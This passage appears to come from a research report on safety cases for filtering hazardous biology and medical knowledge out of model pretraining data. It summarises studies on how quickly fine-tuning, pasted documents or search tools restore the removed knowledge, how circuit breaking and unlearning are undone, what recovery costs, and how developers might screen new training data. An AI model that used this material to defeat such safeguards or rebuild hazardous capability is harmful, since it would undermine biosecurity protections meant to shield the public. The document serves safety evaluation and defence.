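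The team filtered the data for some models with both the keyword list and the classifier, and for others with the list alone. In the strictest version, the list alone removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million, and 9.36% of the documents in the final phase. Adding the classifier in the final phase reduced removals in that phase to 4.96%. With a looser cutoff of 50%, the two stages together would remove only 0.94% of pretraining documents. Running both stages over all the data took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

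Every model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models had less text, so they repeated a little of it to reach the same total. The totals needed to match because a model trained on fewer tokens would also have known less biology.

On the full biology part of WMDP, the unfiltered model scored 52.8%, the strictest filtered model 39.9%, and the model with the classifier in its final phase 41.2%. On the version that scores each answer separately, the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the strictest filtered model scored at chance. Filtering hardly changed general ability.

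Recovery is also measured against the unfiltered model, which itself knows relatively little about hazardous biology. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a public model of similar size, scored 72.4% on the full set, so a filtered model that fully "recovers" in this experiment still knows much less about the subject than models anyone can already download. The experiment can show how hard it is to replace the knowledge that filtering removed, but not how hard it would be to reach a dangerous level.

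### Whether the models held out for 10,000 steps

To test durability, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the 24,453 hazard-related papers, which include those the WMDP questions were based on. Each run made two passes over the papers, for a total of 305 million tokens. They averaged the results of four runs per model, two that adjusted all the weights and two that trained only a small set of added weights.

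They report that the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. The longest comparable test they found in earlier work ran for 3,000 steps, and most were much shorter.

Maiwald and colleagues describe the same experiment differently, writing that it takes up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, to recover the lost performance. If so, the protection had failed by the end of the run, though according to the original account it was still working.

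The reported 10,000 steps appear to be the length of two passes over the papers. Each step used 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens, so 305 million tokens come to about 9,300 steps, which is close to the reported number. The team set this stopping point in advance when it chose the data, so it isn't the step at which a model caught up with the unfiltered one.

O'Brien and colleagues also don't claim that any model caught up. They plot the scores as training proceeds, but their discussion gives no score for the end of the run, and they describe the result as "resistance", which allows for gradual relearning. Their experiment supports the claim that filtered models relearned much more slowly than the alternatives over the range tested. It does not establish how much training a 6.9-billion-weight model needs to recover the knowledge, so a developer shouldn't cite 10,000 steps as either an amount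 that filtering can withstand or an amount that defeats it.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a single run cost about 50 dollars, taking the reported 17 hours on two processors as the total for all four runs. The original wording is ambiguous, and if each run took 17 hours, the cost per run would be about 170 dollars, which is still small. The pretraining figures support the lower estimate. Pretraining one model took 15,632 processor-hours for 550 billion tokens, or about 35 million tokens per processor-hour, and at that speed 305 million tokens take just under nine processor-hours.

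If the models had recovered by the end, recovery costs at most about 50 dollars, and if they hadn't, it costs at least about that much. O'Brien and colleagues also put little weight on the absolute number. They point out that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run a few thousand more.

The amount of added training was also small by the standards of continued pretraining, at 0.055% of the tokens the models had already seen. Foundation-Sec-8B's security corpus was about 17 times as large, and the research papers in TheBioCollection's training mix were about 177 times as large. Each paper also appeared only twice, and a model needs to see a rare fact repeatedly to learn it. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a corpus that covers the same subject many times over.

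### Unrelated text

The other run in *Deep Ignorance* covers the more common case of a developer who adds text for an innocent purpose. O'Brien and colleagues kept the same training settings but replaced the biology papers with WikiText.

Circuit breaking trains a finished model to scramble its internal activations on hazardous text and, like unlearning, leaves much of the knowledge in place. Training on WikiText quickly undid the protection in a circuit-broken model but left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged.

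The circuit-breaking result does not necessarily contradict Dang and colleagues' finding that WikiText restored nothing to an unlearned model. Their largest run was about 3 million tokens, while these runs were designed to be much longer, and the two teams used different methods to suppress the knowledge.

The result for filtered models is what one would expect if the knowledge is really absent, since encyclopedia articles mostly don't contain the filtered facts and there is no hidden knowledge for general training to expose. This is the best reason to prefer filtering in a model that other people will adapt, because most of them will add text unrelated to weapons. The result doesn't cover training on text from the filtered field itself, and harmless data from related fields can restore some skills, as happened with protein models fine-tuned on non-viral mutations.

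### Filtering words instead of documents

Filtering out whole documents is crude because a news story about a drought may contain one sentence on food poisoning, and the filter must either discard the story or keep the sentence. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead.

The researchers lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in. They aimed to train a model that knows little about medicine but keeps its knowledge of biology, which is about as closely related a field as they could have chosen.

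They first needed labels for individual tokens, which did not exist. They took an existing model with 9 billion weights, used a tool to break its internal activations into thousands of features, and picked out about 600 that respond to medical content. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, and also counted neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. This gave them enough examples to train a much smaller classifier, which they ran over the entire pretraining corpus.

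About 77% of the documents contained at least one token labeled medical, but a document-level classifier flagged only 18% of all documents as medical, so a document filter would miss medical tokens in many documents. Only half of the tokens in the flagged documents were medical, so removing those documents would discard the other half unnecessarily.

Rathi and Radford tried two ways to filter a token. In loss masking, the model still receives the medical words as context but gets no training signal for predicting them. Removal also replaces the words with a blank marker, so the model never receives them. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights using each method, document filtering, or no filter.

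Their headline result is a compute slowdown of 7,000 times for removal at the largest size, against about 30 times for document filtering. The slowdown compares the filtered model with a hypothetical unfiltered one that is equally bad at medicine:

slowdown = (compute used to train the filtered model) / (compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same medical loss)

A 7,000-fold slowdown means the largest filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model would after 1/7,000 of the training compute.

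The slowdown is so large partly because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of compute lowers the loss by 5%. A filtered model whose loss is 29% higher than normal would then have a slowdown of about 30, and one whose loss is 93% higher would have a slowdown of about 7,000. The second model's loss is only 1.5 times the first's, but its slowdown is more than 200 times as large.

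The larger figure, 7,000, also probably relies on extrapolation. Training text grew in proportion to model size in these experiments, so compute grew with the square of the size, and the smallest model used roughly 1/900 of the compute of the largest. To find an unfiltered model with 1/7,000 of the compute, Rathi and Radford would have had to extend their fitted line past the smallest model. "Thousands of times" is a fair summary, but 7,000 shouldn't be taken as precise.

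The effect was also large on other tests. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored near chance. A stronger model graded written answers to common health questions and rated the token-filtered models about a tenth as correct as the unfiltered one. Some of the token-filtered models' answers just repeated the same word. Scores on subjects outside medicine and biology didn't drop noticeably.

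Filtering also became more effective as the models grew, since the unfiltered models improved at medicine faster than the filtered ones. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

Filtering is also less effective when it starts late. Leaving the data unfiltered for the first 40% of training and filtering from then on shrank the slowdown by about a factor of ten. A developer who starts from someone else's unfiltered model and carefully filters only the continued pretraining data can't claim the benefits of filtering, because most of what the model knows about the topic will have come from the earlier training.

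### Fine-tuning after token filtering

The slowdown doesn't measure how much training it takes to restore the filtered knowledge, because a model with a 7,000-fold slowdown in medicine has still learned grammar, reasoning and a good deal of biology. It has much less to learn than a model starting from nothing.

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed and counted the tokens it needed to match the unfiltered model's medical loss. For comparison, they applied RMU, an unlearning method that misdirects a model's activations, to unfiltered models. For each model they chose the learning rate that restored the knowledge fastest, which makes the test fair and demanding.

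At 1.8 billion weights, the token requirements relative to RMU were:

| Protection | Compute slowdown in medicine | Tokens needed to undo it, relative to RMU |
|---|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning) | Not applicable | 1 |
| Document filtering | About 30 | 1.5 |
| Token filtering, loss masking | Not given as a number | 3 |
| Token filtering, removal | Over 7,000 | 13 |

Removal causes a slowdown more than 200 times that of document filtering, but restoring the knowledge takes only about 9 times as much training. A safety case that used the slowdown to measure tamper resistance would badly overstate it.

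The row for document filtering also shows less resistance than one would expect from *Deep Ignorance*, which filtered documents and reported more than ten times the resistance of its best alternative. The two studies used different fields, model sizes and alternatives. They also used different measures. Rathi and Radford measured the tokens needed for full recovery on a loss, while *Deep Ignorance* compared test scores over a run of fixed length. Even so, in Rathi and Radford's results, token removal is an order of magnitude harder to undo than unlearning, but document filtering is not.

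Undoing either RMU or filtering by fine-tuning took a smaller share of pretraining compute in larger models, and the share fell faster for RMU. The RMU model's medical loss started about three times as high as the token-removal model's but dropped steeply within a few steps, whereas the filtered models improved gradually. This difference helps distinguish hidden knowledge from knowledge that a model has to learn.

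### Proteins

Maiwald and colleagues measured recovery more directly in their protein study, because they tracked filtered models until they performed as well as unfiltered ones. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, each on about 315 billion tokens of protein sequence. Then they fine-tuned the filtered models on the 434,907 viral proteins that the filter had removed, for up to 5,000 steps and 1.31 billion tokens.

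A model counted as recovered at the first check where it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. The team checked only every 500 steps or so, so each cost is a range. The table gives the costs for models trained without viral proteins or their lookalikes. Compute is in exaFLOPs (billions of billions of arithmetic operations), and most of the dollar amounts use the paper's rate of $4 per hour for an H100 processor.

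| Weights | Predicting hidden letters in viral proteins | Cost | Predicting effects of viral mutations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million or fewer | Under 0.04 | Under $0.15 | Under 0.15 | Under $0.50 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 | Under 0.15 | Under $0.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 | 0.6–1.2 | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 | 4.8–7.1 | $16–23 |

The cost rises steeply with model size, but from a very low starting point. The letter-prediction figures also come from the viral proteins that took the longest to relearn, which are mostly from viruses that infect bacteria. Proteins from human viruses cost less to restore. At 650 million weights, those from pathogens on biosecurity control lists took only 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs, or about $4 to $6, and performance on those from influenza A and other human viruses had recovered by the first check.

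Maiwald and colleagues checked whether the restored knowledge was good enough for further work, and not just for a test, by training the recovered 3-billion-weight model and the unfiltered one on the same laboratory measurements of mutations. By this measure, the recovery was complete. On viral proteins, the recovered model scored within 0.001 of the unfiltered one, while the filtered model trailed the unfiltered one by 0.063.

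At 650 million weights, restoring the viral knowledge made the model slightly worse at non-viral proteins, raising its loss on them by 0.011 to 0.026. Its loss on viral proteins had fallen by much more, 0.36 to 0.44, and someone interested in viruses wouldn't care about the decline on other proteins.

Even these estimates may overstate the cost, because the team tried only ordinary training of all the weights and deliberately used cautious assumptions when converting compute to dollars. They concluded that filtering selectively weakens protein models but isn't a robust safeguard on its own.

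### Whether larger models cost more to restore

Maiwald and colleagues report that larger models needed a larger fraction of their pretraining tokens to recover the filtered knowledge, and note that this contradicts Rathi and Radford, who found that larger models needed a smaller fraction. The disagreement matters to developers who want to know whether experiments on small models overstate or understate the protection that filtering gives large ones.

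Much of the conflict comes from how the two teams chose the amount of training text. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, which is the efficient way to train them, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same 315 billion tokens. If larger models need more tokens to recover the knowledge, those tokens must be a larger fraction of a fixed training total, but they can be a smaller fraction of a total that grows as fast as the model.

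Recovery on the letter-prediction task took 9 to 16 times as much compute in the model with 650 million weights as in the one with 150 million. Processing each token takes about four times as much compute in the larger model, so recovery needed roughly two to four times as many tokens. If the pretraining text had grown in proportion to the number of weights, by 4.3 times, the tokens needed for recovery would have stayed about the same as a share of pretraining tokens, or fallen.

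The evidence that the model with 3 billion weights needed more tokens than the one with 650 million is weak. The larger model uses 4.1 times as much compute per token, according to the paper. Dividing its 14 to 24 exaFLOPs by 4.1 gives 3.4 to 5.9, a range that includes the smaller model's 4.1 to 4.6, so the two may well have needed the same number of tokens. The larger model's range is wide because the team checked that model only four times.

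So the results are compatible. Recovery takes more compute in a larger protein model, mostly because each token takes more compute to train on, but it may still be a shrinking share of the compute the developer used for pretraining. The differences in subject and type of model may also help explain the results, and neither team trained several copies of each model to measure how much results vary by chance.

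Maiwald and colleagues suggest that cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. That seems optimistic if the token count levels off. Restoring a model with 70 billion weights would cost between 1,000 and 2,000 dollars at the same number of tokens as the 3-billion-weight model. This is a rough extrapolation from protein models, but it suggests that size alone won't make recovery unaffordable for a company or a well-funded attacker.

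For a claim that a model lacks hazardous knowledge, the number of tokens needed to restore that knowledge is more useful than the fraction. A later developer knows how many tokens from the field they plan to add, and can compare that with the number that restored the knowledge in a similar model.

### Evo 2 and modular pretraining

The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes from its pretraining data. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model on some of those genomes. According to Maiwald and colleagues, who share an author with that study, the fine-tuning improved some of the model's abilities that could be misused.

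This shows that the filter can be weakened after release, and it fits the finding of Wei and colleagues that Evo 2 soon learned a missing viral species from its relatives. But nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with, so we can't tell whether the fine-tuning restored a tenth of what filtering had removed or all of it, or how much training recovery takes. The lack of a comparison model is the main reason Maiwald and colleagues trained their own models in matched pairs.

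Modular pretraining is another way to produce a model without certain knowledge. The developer keeps the relevant data in training but steers what the model learns from it into a small, known part of the weights, then deletes that part before release. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) describe a version of this in *Modular pretraining enables access control*.

Its advantage is that one training run can produce two models, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. With ordinary filtering, a developer would have to train a second model or retrain the filtered one on the missing text. It may also tolerate labelling mistakes better because, as Rathi and Radford explain, once a part of the model specialises in a topic, it may pick up unlabelled examples of that topic.

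Roland and colleagues compared models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. According to Maiwald and colleagues' summary, this comparison also showed that filtering weakens larger models more. The result extends the trend to models almost three times as large as those of Rathi and Radford.

Deleting part of a model removes knowledge only to the extent that training confined the knowledge to that part. If some of it spread to the remaining weights, it may be only suppressed, and a little further training on text from the field might restore it, as happens after unlearning. A developer who relies on this method would need to compare the reduced model with one trained on filtered data, both before and after training the two further on the same text. The developer would also have to keep the full model secret, because anyone who obtained it would have the knowledge without further training.

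### Compute is cheap, and data may be too

With compute this cheap, the remaining obstacle to restoring filtered knowledge is finding or making the text, as O'Brien and colleagues argue in defence of filtering. They note that WMDP cost over $200,000 to make, and suggest that good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a good deal of expert help. Data on real weapons should be harder to assemble than WMDP's safer material. They also acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort spent on such data relates to its effect on the model.

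The argument has some force for an attacker who needs facts that aren't in the published literature, but $200,000 is a poor estimate of what the data in their experiment cost. That figure covers three fields and includes the questions that experts wrote and checked. The team fine-tuned on published biology papers, and for that text the money paid only for choosing which papers to include.

Someone who adds a whole literature doesn't need to pick out the hazardous papers. The papers in the biology set come from PubMed, as do most of the 54 billion tokens of research papers that Seo and colleagues used to train their biology model. A team that did the same with a filtered language model would probably restore many of the documents the original developer had removed, even if it didn't know they had been removed. The hazardous papers would be a small part of the total, but the total is so large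 that they could still exceed 305 million tokens.

Computing costs would not stop such a team. Foundation-Sec-8B was trained on 5.1 billion additional tokens. Training a 6.9-billion-weight model on that many tokens would take about 145 processor-hours at the speed of the pretraining runs in *Deep Ignorance*, and would cost roughly 600 dollars.

Choosing the training data takes almost no effort for biological sequences, because public databases label viral proteins by species. Maiwald and colleagues therefore left the work of finding data out of their estimates, but they warn that it may be harder for other kinds of model. They think filtering needs to be combined with controls on access to the data or the models.

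Both teams withheld materials that could help restore the filtered knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues released their models but not the documents that the filter had removed. Maiwald and colleagues released neither their model weights nor the removed data.

The data argument therefore supports some inability claims better than others. Ordinary continued pretraining is unlikely to teach a model facts that experts share only in person or that governments keep secret, because no ordinary corpus contains them. Facts in published papers stay missing only if nobody trains the model on those papers, and a developer who has released the weights can't stop others from doing so.

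### Text supplied at the time of use

A model can use facts it didn't learn in training if a user pastes a paper containing them into the prompt or the model finds the paper with a search tool. This requires no further training and doesn't change the model's weights.

O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 new questions, each based on the abstract of a hazard-related paper, so that an expert could answer from memory but a layperson would have to read the abstract. They tested the models on these questions with and without the abstracts, and the filtered models did well when they had the abstracts.

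Filtering fails when the prompt contains the answer because it removes facts about one topic but not the general skill of reading, which a language model learns from every kind of text. The model can match the question to the sentence that states the answer and repeat it, even with no background in the subject. To prevent this with data alone, the developer would have to produce a model that reads badly.

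Circuit breaking, by contrast, disrupts how the model processes hazardous text wherever the text comes from. Models with circuit breaking did poorly on the questions even when they were given the answer. Combining it with filtering also made the models more resistant to several other attacks, including prompts that contained worked examples. But every combination failed when the team fine-tuned a model on the hazard-related papers and then gave it the abstracts. Since training on WikiText alone undid circuit breaking, a developer can't count on it after someone else has trained the model further.

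Refusal training may add another layer of protection. Rathi and Radford briefly trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions. The models trained with token removal refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and didn't start refusing ordinary requests. To refuse, a model apparently only needs to detect that a question is about something unfamiliar. But refusals are a safeguard, and an inability claim has to hold without them.

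How much the open-book result matters depends on where the text comes from. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a model can find a document by searching the web, so can the user, and the model then adds little. That's true of simple questions like theirs, whose answers are in a single abstract. The argument is weaker for a user who can find the papers but needs a model to explain them, connect them and spot his mistakes.

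Some protein models look up related sequences while they run. Maiwald and colleagues expect that filtering may do less for these models, because a user could supply the related viral sequences that were missing from training.

A developer of a closed model can use the same weakness to its benefit. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the sensitive knowledge in a database that the developer controls and giving the filtered model access to it only for approved researchers. This works only while the developer also controls what goes into the prompt.

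A developer who claims that filtering has left a model unable to do something hazardous should state whether the model could use documents and search tools during testing. Closed-book questions test only what the model knows. If the deployed system can search, it differs from the system the developer tested, even if the weights are the same.

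## Screening a data change before training

Researchers usually measure how added data changes a model by training it first and testing it afterward. A developer planning a long, expensive training run would rather know the effects in advance. Screening a data change means judging, before the main training run, which inability claims it could invalidate.

### What a screen has to decide

A screen starts with a model, a list of inability claims about it, and a proposed data change. The change covers which documents the model will see, how often, and when in training. The developer wants to know which of the claims the change could make false.

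In the safety margin inequality, A + e + d < T, the screen has to supply d, the ability that the new training adds, before the training has happened. Any estimate of d can be wrong, so a developer should clear a claim only if

A + e + d̂ + u < T

where d̂ is the predicted gain and u is the most by which the prediction might fall short. Take the company whose virology claim fails at 60% and whose model scores 30%. Suppose its testers allow 5 points for ability they failed to draw out, and a screen predicts that the hospital's medical journals will add 8 points. If that prediction could be 10 points too low, the total is 53 and the claim survives. If it could be 20 points too low, the total is 63, and the company has to flag the same journals on the same best guess. A method whose error nobody has measured can't clear a claim at all, and for hazardous knowledge nobody seems to have measured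 the error of any method.

The effect of a data change also depends on the model's history. Ten passages of general biology undid most of the unlearning in Zephyr-7B, but they would have almost no effect on a model that never learned the hazardous facts. Screening the passages alone would not distinguish between these two cases.

A screen can make two kinds of error. A false clearance passes a change that invalidates a claim about what the model doesn't know. If the developer keeps the weights private, tests on the finished model may still catch the mistake, and the developer loses a training run. If the developer relies on the screen and publishes the weights, nobody can undo the error. A false alarm flags a harmless change, and the developer runs extra tests or gives up useful data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that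 an overly aggressive filter for weapons-related text mainly harmed ordinary chemistry and biology, the subjects a hospital or drug company most wants to add.

False clearances are usually worse than false alarms, so a sensible screen errs toward false alarms. But a screen that flags every biology document gives the hospital no new information.

### Matching claims to topics

The easiest method is to compare subjects. The developer lists the fields relevant to each claim, labels the new data by field, and checks for overlap. For a claim about virology, this check would flag a corpus of medical journals and pass a corpus of tax law.

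Topic labels can work well at the scale of the web. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) labels 24 trillion tokens of web pages with subject codes like those in a library catalogue. In a sample of 104 million documents, the single code for mathematics found 98.0% of the pages from 42 websites that people had vetted as mathematical, while keeping only 0.5% of the sample. A simple word-based classifier had to keep nearly half of the sample to find as many. The same kind of classifier found only 25.2% of the vetted programming pages.

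These were whole pages from sites devoted to the subject, which are about the easiest case. A paragraph on toxins in a history of the First World War would be coded as history. In the web corpus that Rathi and Radford filtered, most documents with some medical content did not count as medical overall.

Topic matching also assumes that the harm requires certain knowledge and that the developer knows which fields supply it. Protein models improved at predicting viral mutations after fine-tuning on experiments that involved no viruses, so a developer screening only for virology would have cleared that data. The method is almost useless for computer security, because defensive and offensive text would contain the same code.

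### Counting relevant text with a classifier

A classifier gives a finer answer because it scores each document or token, which lets the developer add up the relevant ones. Its recall is the share of relevant text that it catches, and its precision is the share of the text it flags that is actually relevant. Researchers often combine the two as F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which reaches 1 only if both equal 1.

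A screen falsely clears a data change mainly by missing hazardous text, so it needs high recall on the corpus being screened. Developers usually measure recall on other documents. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had no labelled weapons-related text, so they used a Claude model's answers to WMDP questions as harmful documents and its answers to ordinary science questions as harmless ones. Of the several kinds of classifier they compared, a large model working from written rules did best, with an F1 of 0.96, and a small fine-tuned model came close, with 0.94.

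The large model was too expensive to run over a whole pretraining corpus, so the team filtered the data with the small model and, in another version, added the large one as a second step. Filtering with the small model alone lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, about a third of the way to the 25% expected from guessing. When the team added the large model, despite its F1 of 0.96, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on WMDP than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

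Rathi and Radford's best token classifier disagreed with their reference labels about 11% of the time. When they deliberately made it worse by flipping labels at random, the first small increases in error made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by lowering the cutoff so that the classifier caught nearly everything relevant, along with a good deal that wasn't. A developer can do the same in a screen with little downside, since flagging a harmless document for a count doesn't remove it from training.

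A more basic problem is that classifiers detect a text's topic, but the developer needs to know what a model will learn from it. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this limitation in their own classifier. They recall that GPT-2, a 2019 model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through them, and a document-level language filter would have passed those documents as English. A classifier trained on papers is also of little use on protein sequences or lists of chemical structures.

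### Data attribution

Data attribution estimates how much each training document changes a given answer, regardless of the document's topic. *MAGIC* (2025) defines predictive data attribution as building a function that forecasts a model's behaviour directly from the choice of training data, which is what screening requires.

For any piece of text, the gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that shows how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Training on a document moves the weights a small step against the document's gradient. Suppose a model has only two weights, a test question has the gradient (1, 2), and a document has the gradient (2, 1). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 1×2 + 2×1 = 4. With a step size of 0.01, training on that document lowers the loss on the question by about 0.04. A document with the gradient (−2, 1) gives 0, so training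 on it should leave that loss about the same. An attribution method does this calculation for every document and ranks the documents by the result. Influence functions, a widely used family of methods, also correct for how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared four methods on GPT-2. They retrained the model 400 times and measured how well each method's scores predicted the actual results, using a rank correlation where 1 is perfect.

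| Method | What it needs | Correlation with actual retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The full training run, traced backward step by step | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Several checkpoints from the run | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | One checkpoint | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | One checkpoint, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

The accurate method works only after the training run, so it can't be used to screen the data. Before the run, the developer has only the current checkpoint and has to use something like the methods in the bottom two rows, whose scores are only loosely related to the result of training.

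Screening data before training is harder than the test, because the methods in the test had a model that had already trained on the data. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) considers attribution without training the target model, using the checkpoint from before fine-tuning or even a model with random weights. According to the paper, this departs from the theory behind many of the methods, though the gradients may still give a useful signal.

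Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue for using attribution to choose pretraining data but acknowledge several obstacles. A document's value depends on what the model already knows. Text that helped build an ability may add little once the model has it, and text that did nothing earlier may become useful once the model has learned what it builds on. Adding up the scores of single documents doesn't give the effect of the whole group, which is what a screen of a corpus needs to measure. They also warn that attribution provides little information when a model scores near chance on the test, as models that developers claim lack hazardous knowledge usually do.

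Matlin and colleagues take their main example from Coalson and colleagues' (2025) work on toxic language. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores cut toxicity by 10% at most. Removing half of all documents cut it by a third but made the model noticeably worse at ordinary text. Scoring tokens instead of documents, and correcting for common words that had inflated the scores, worked far better.

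Very few published tests deal with hazardous knowledge, and the clearest is a case study by Quirke and colleagues. They trained one of the strictly filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* on another 130 million tokens, mostly from the hazard-related biology papers, and used the attribution method MAGIC to score each token by its effect on WMDP's cleaned-up biology questions. When they retrained without the top-scoring 10% of tokens, the loss on the questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. Attribution can find the text that matters for a hazardous-knowledge test, at least in a concentrated corpus and after training. No published study seems to have used attribution, or any other method, to predict how much a new corpus would raise a WMDP score and then trained the model to check the prediction.

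There is some evidence that attribution misses influences that people would also miss. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tests whether attribution can find the cause when one model passes a preference for an animal to another through data unrelated to animals. The high-scoring data carried more of the preference than the low-scoring data, but the separation was much stronger for dogs than for elephants, and the paper's answer, given in its subtitle, is "Not Reliably". Animal preferences are very different from knowledge of virology, so this result is only limited evidence about hazardous facts.

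Attribution scores are also sensitive information. Matlin and colleagues point out that a map of which data produce which skills could help someone concentrate harmful skills, so a developer who screened for hazardous biology this way would have to keep the ranking private.

### Pilot runs on small models

A pilot run tests a data change on a small scale instead of predicting its effect. The developer trains two small models that differ only in whether their training included the proposed data, then compares their scores. Unlike the methods above, a pilot captures the effects of repetition and of interactions between documents, because a model is trained on the data.

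Small models can fail to show an effect that large models show clearly. Maiwald and colleagues tested the reverse of adding data by removing viral proteins from the training data of models at five sizes. Filtering significantly hurt the prediction of viral mutation effects only at the two largest sizes, lowering the correlation by 0.068 at 650 million weights and by 0.124 at 3 billion. A developer who piloted the addition of viral proteins at 150 million weights before training a 3-billion-weight model would have found no significant gain and approved the change.

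Language models have the same problem. Rathi and Radford found that their models with fewer than 1.8 billion weights did too poorly on medical exam questions to show whether filtering had any effect. If small models can't pass a test, they get the same result on it with and without the added data.

Matlin and colleagues report that the tokens Coalson and colleagues selected using a 160-million-weight model also worked for models of up to 1 billion weights. But these models shared a training corpus, so this doesn't show that the results of a pilot on one corpus would hold for another.

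A positive pilot is therefore much more informative than a negative one. If a small model gains hazardous knowledge from the new data, a larger model probably will too, since the larger models in these studies generally gained more from the same kind of data. The developer learns little if the small model gains nothing. It may be better to train a copy of the real checkpoint briefly on a sample of the new corpus. This tests the full-size model but with less training, so it could still miss facts that a model learns only after many repetitions.

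### Loss on reference texts

Developers can learn more from a small pilot by measuring loss instead of test scores. They hold reference texts on the subject of the claim out of training and measure how well the model predicts them after training with and without the new data. Multiple-choice answers are scored only as right or wrong, so the loss can show a slight improvement long before the model gets more questions right.

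In Maiwald and colleagues' results, loss was more sensitive to filtering than mutation prediction was. Averaged over all viral proteins, filtering raised the loss significantly at every size, including sizes where mutation prediction showed no clear effect. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses a related measure on exam questions. It records the probability the model assigns to the text of the right answer instead of counting correct answers, because its models have at most about 1 billion weights and accuracy at that size can be near chance.

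The reference texts have to cover the whole subject. In Maiwald and colleagues' largest model trained without viral proteins, retroviruses alone accounted for about 77.5% of the total performance loss across the viral families with enough test sequences. A reference set with few retroviruses would have made the filter look much less effective. Glarou and Jaggi added test texts from outside sources because the classifier that chose which documents to remove also chose some of the test documents, so both sets may miss the same kinds of text.

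A model can reach a low loss on a subject by picking up the style of its journal articles without learning its facts. An unlearned model can also have a high loss and still hold the knowledge. There is no agreed way to convert loss into the test score at which a claim fails. Reference texts are probably most useful for comparing the new model with one that definitely has the knowledge.

Chen and colleagues also tried using loss to classify documents. They gave one model weapons-related text, either in training or in its prompt, and marked a document as harmful if this "canary" model had a much lower loss on it than an ordinary model did. This method scored below both the rule-based classifier and the small fine-tuned one on their synthetic documents. It also requires the developer to build a model with some of the knowledge that the screen is meant to keep out.

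### Extrapolating from scaling laws

Several pilots of increasing size may reveal a trend that a single small pilot could miss. The developer trains matched pairs of models, with and without the new data, at, say, four sizes, fits a curve to the gap between the paired models, and extends it to the size of the main model. Such fits can be accurate for some quantities. Qiao and colleagues' formula for long documents predicted the loss of larger models within about 2%.

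The gap between unfiltered and filtered models seems to grow steadily with model size in the studies that measured it. As Maiwald and colleagues' models increased in size from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered models but by only 0.071 in those trained without viral proteins.

The predicted gap depends heavily on the choice of curve. Suppose a developer had only the two significant gaps, 0.068 at 650 million weights and 0.124 at 3 billion, and wanted to predict the gap at 15 billion. If the gap rises by a fixed amount each time the model doubles in size, the prediction is 0.18, which a safety margin of 0.20 would cover. If it rises by a fixed percentage with each doubling, the prediction is 0.23, which exceeds that margin. Both curves pass exactly through the two data points.

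Extrapolation also assumes that nothing new happens at larger model sizes. This is especially risky for an inability claim, because a curve fitted to small models would not show that a larger one could learn a dangerous skill from a handful of examples.

### Grading biological data by risk

All these methods require the developer to work out what a corpus contains. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading biological data by risk when scientists create it, so that the label stays with the data. The proposal follows a call for data controls by more than 100 researchers at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, makes the policy case.

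The framework has five Biosecurity Data Levels, or BDLs. Each is defined by what an AI system could learn from the data.

| Level | What a model could learn | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited users |
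| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility and immune evasion, for virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of each use |
| BDL-4 | Enhanced versions of such traits, for virus families that could cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, researchers would work inside secure computing environments, bringing their code to the data so that the data never leave. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, under rules from an independent board, and could appeal.

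Bloomfield and colleagues designed the levels to control access, but a developer could also use them to screen new training data. The developer would assign each inability claim the lowest level of data that threatens it. A claim that a model knows nothing specific about animal viruses would fail the screen with any BDL-1 data, while a claim that it can't predict which changes make a human virus more transmissible might pass with BDL-1 data and fail with BDL-3 data. The check would take minutes and wouldn't require a model.

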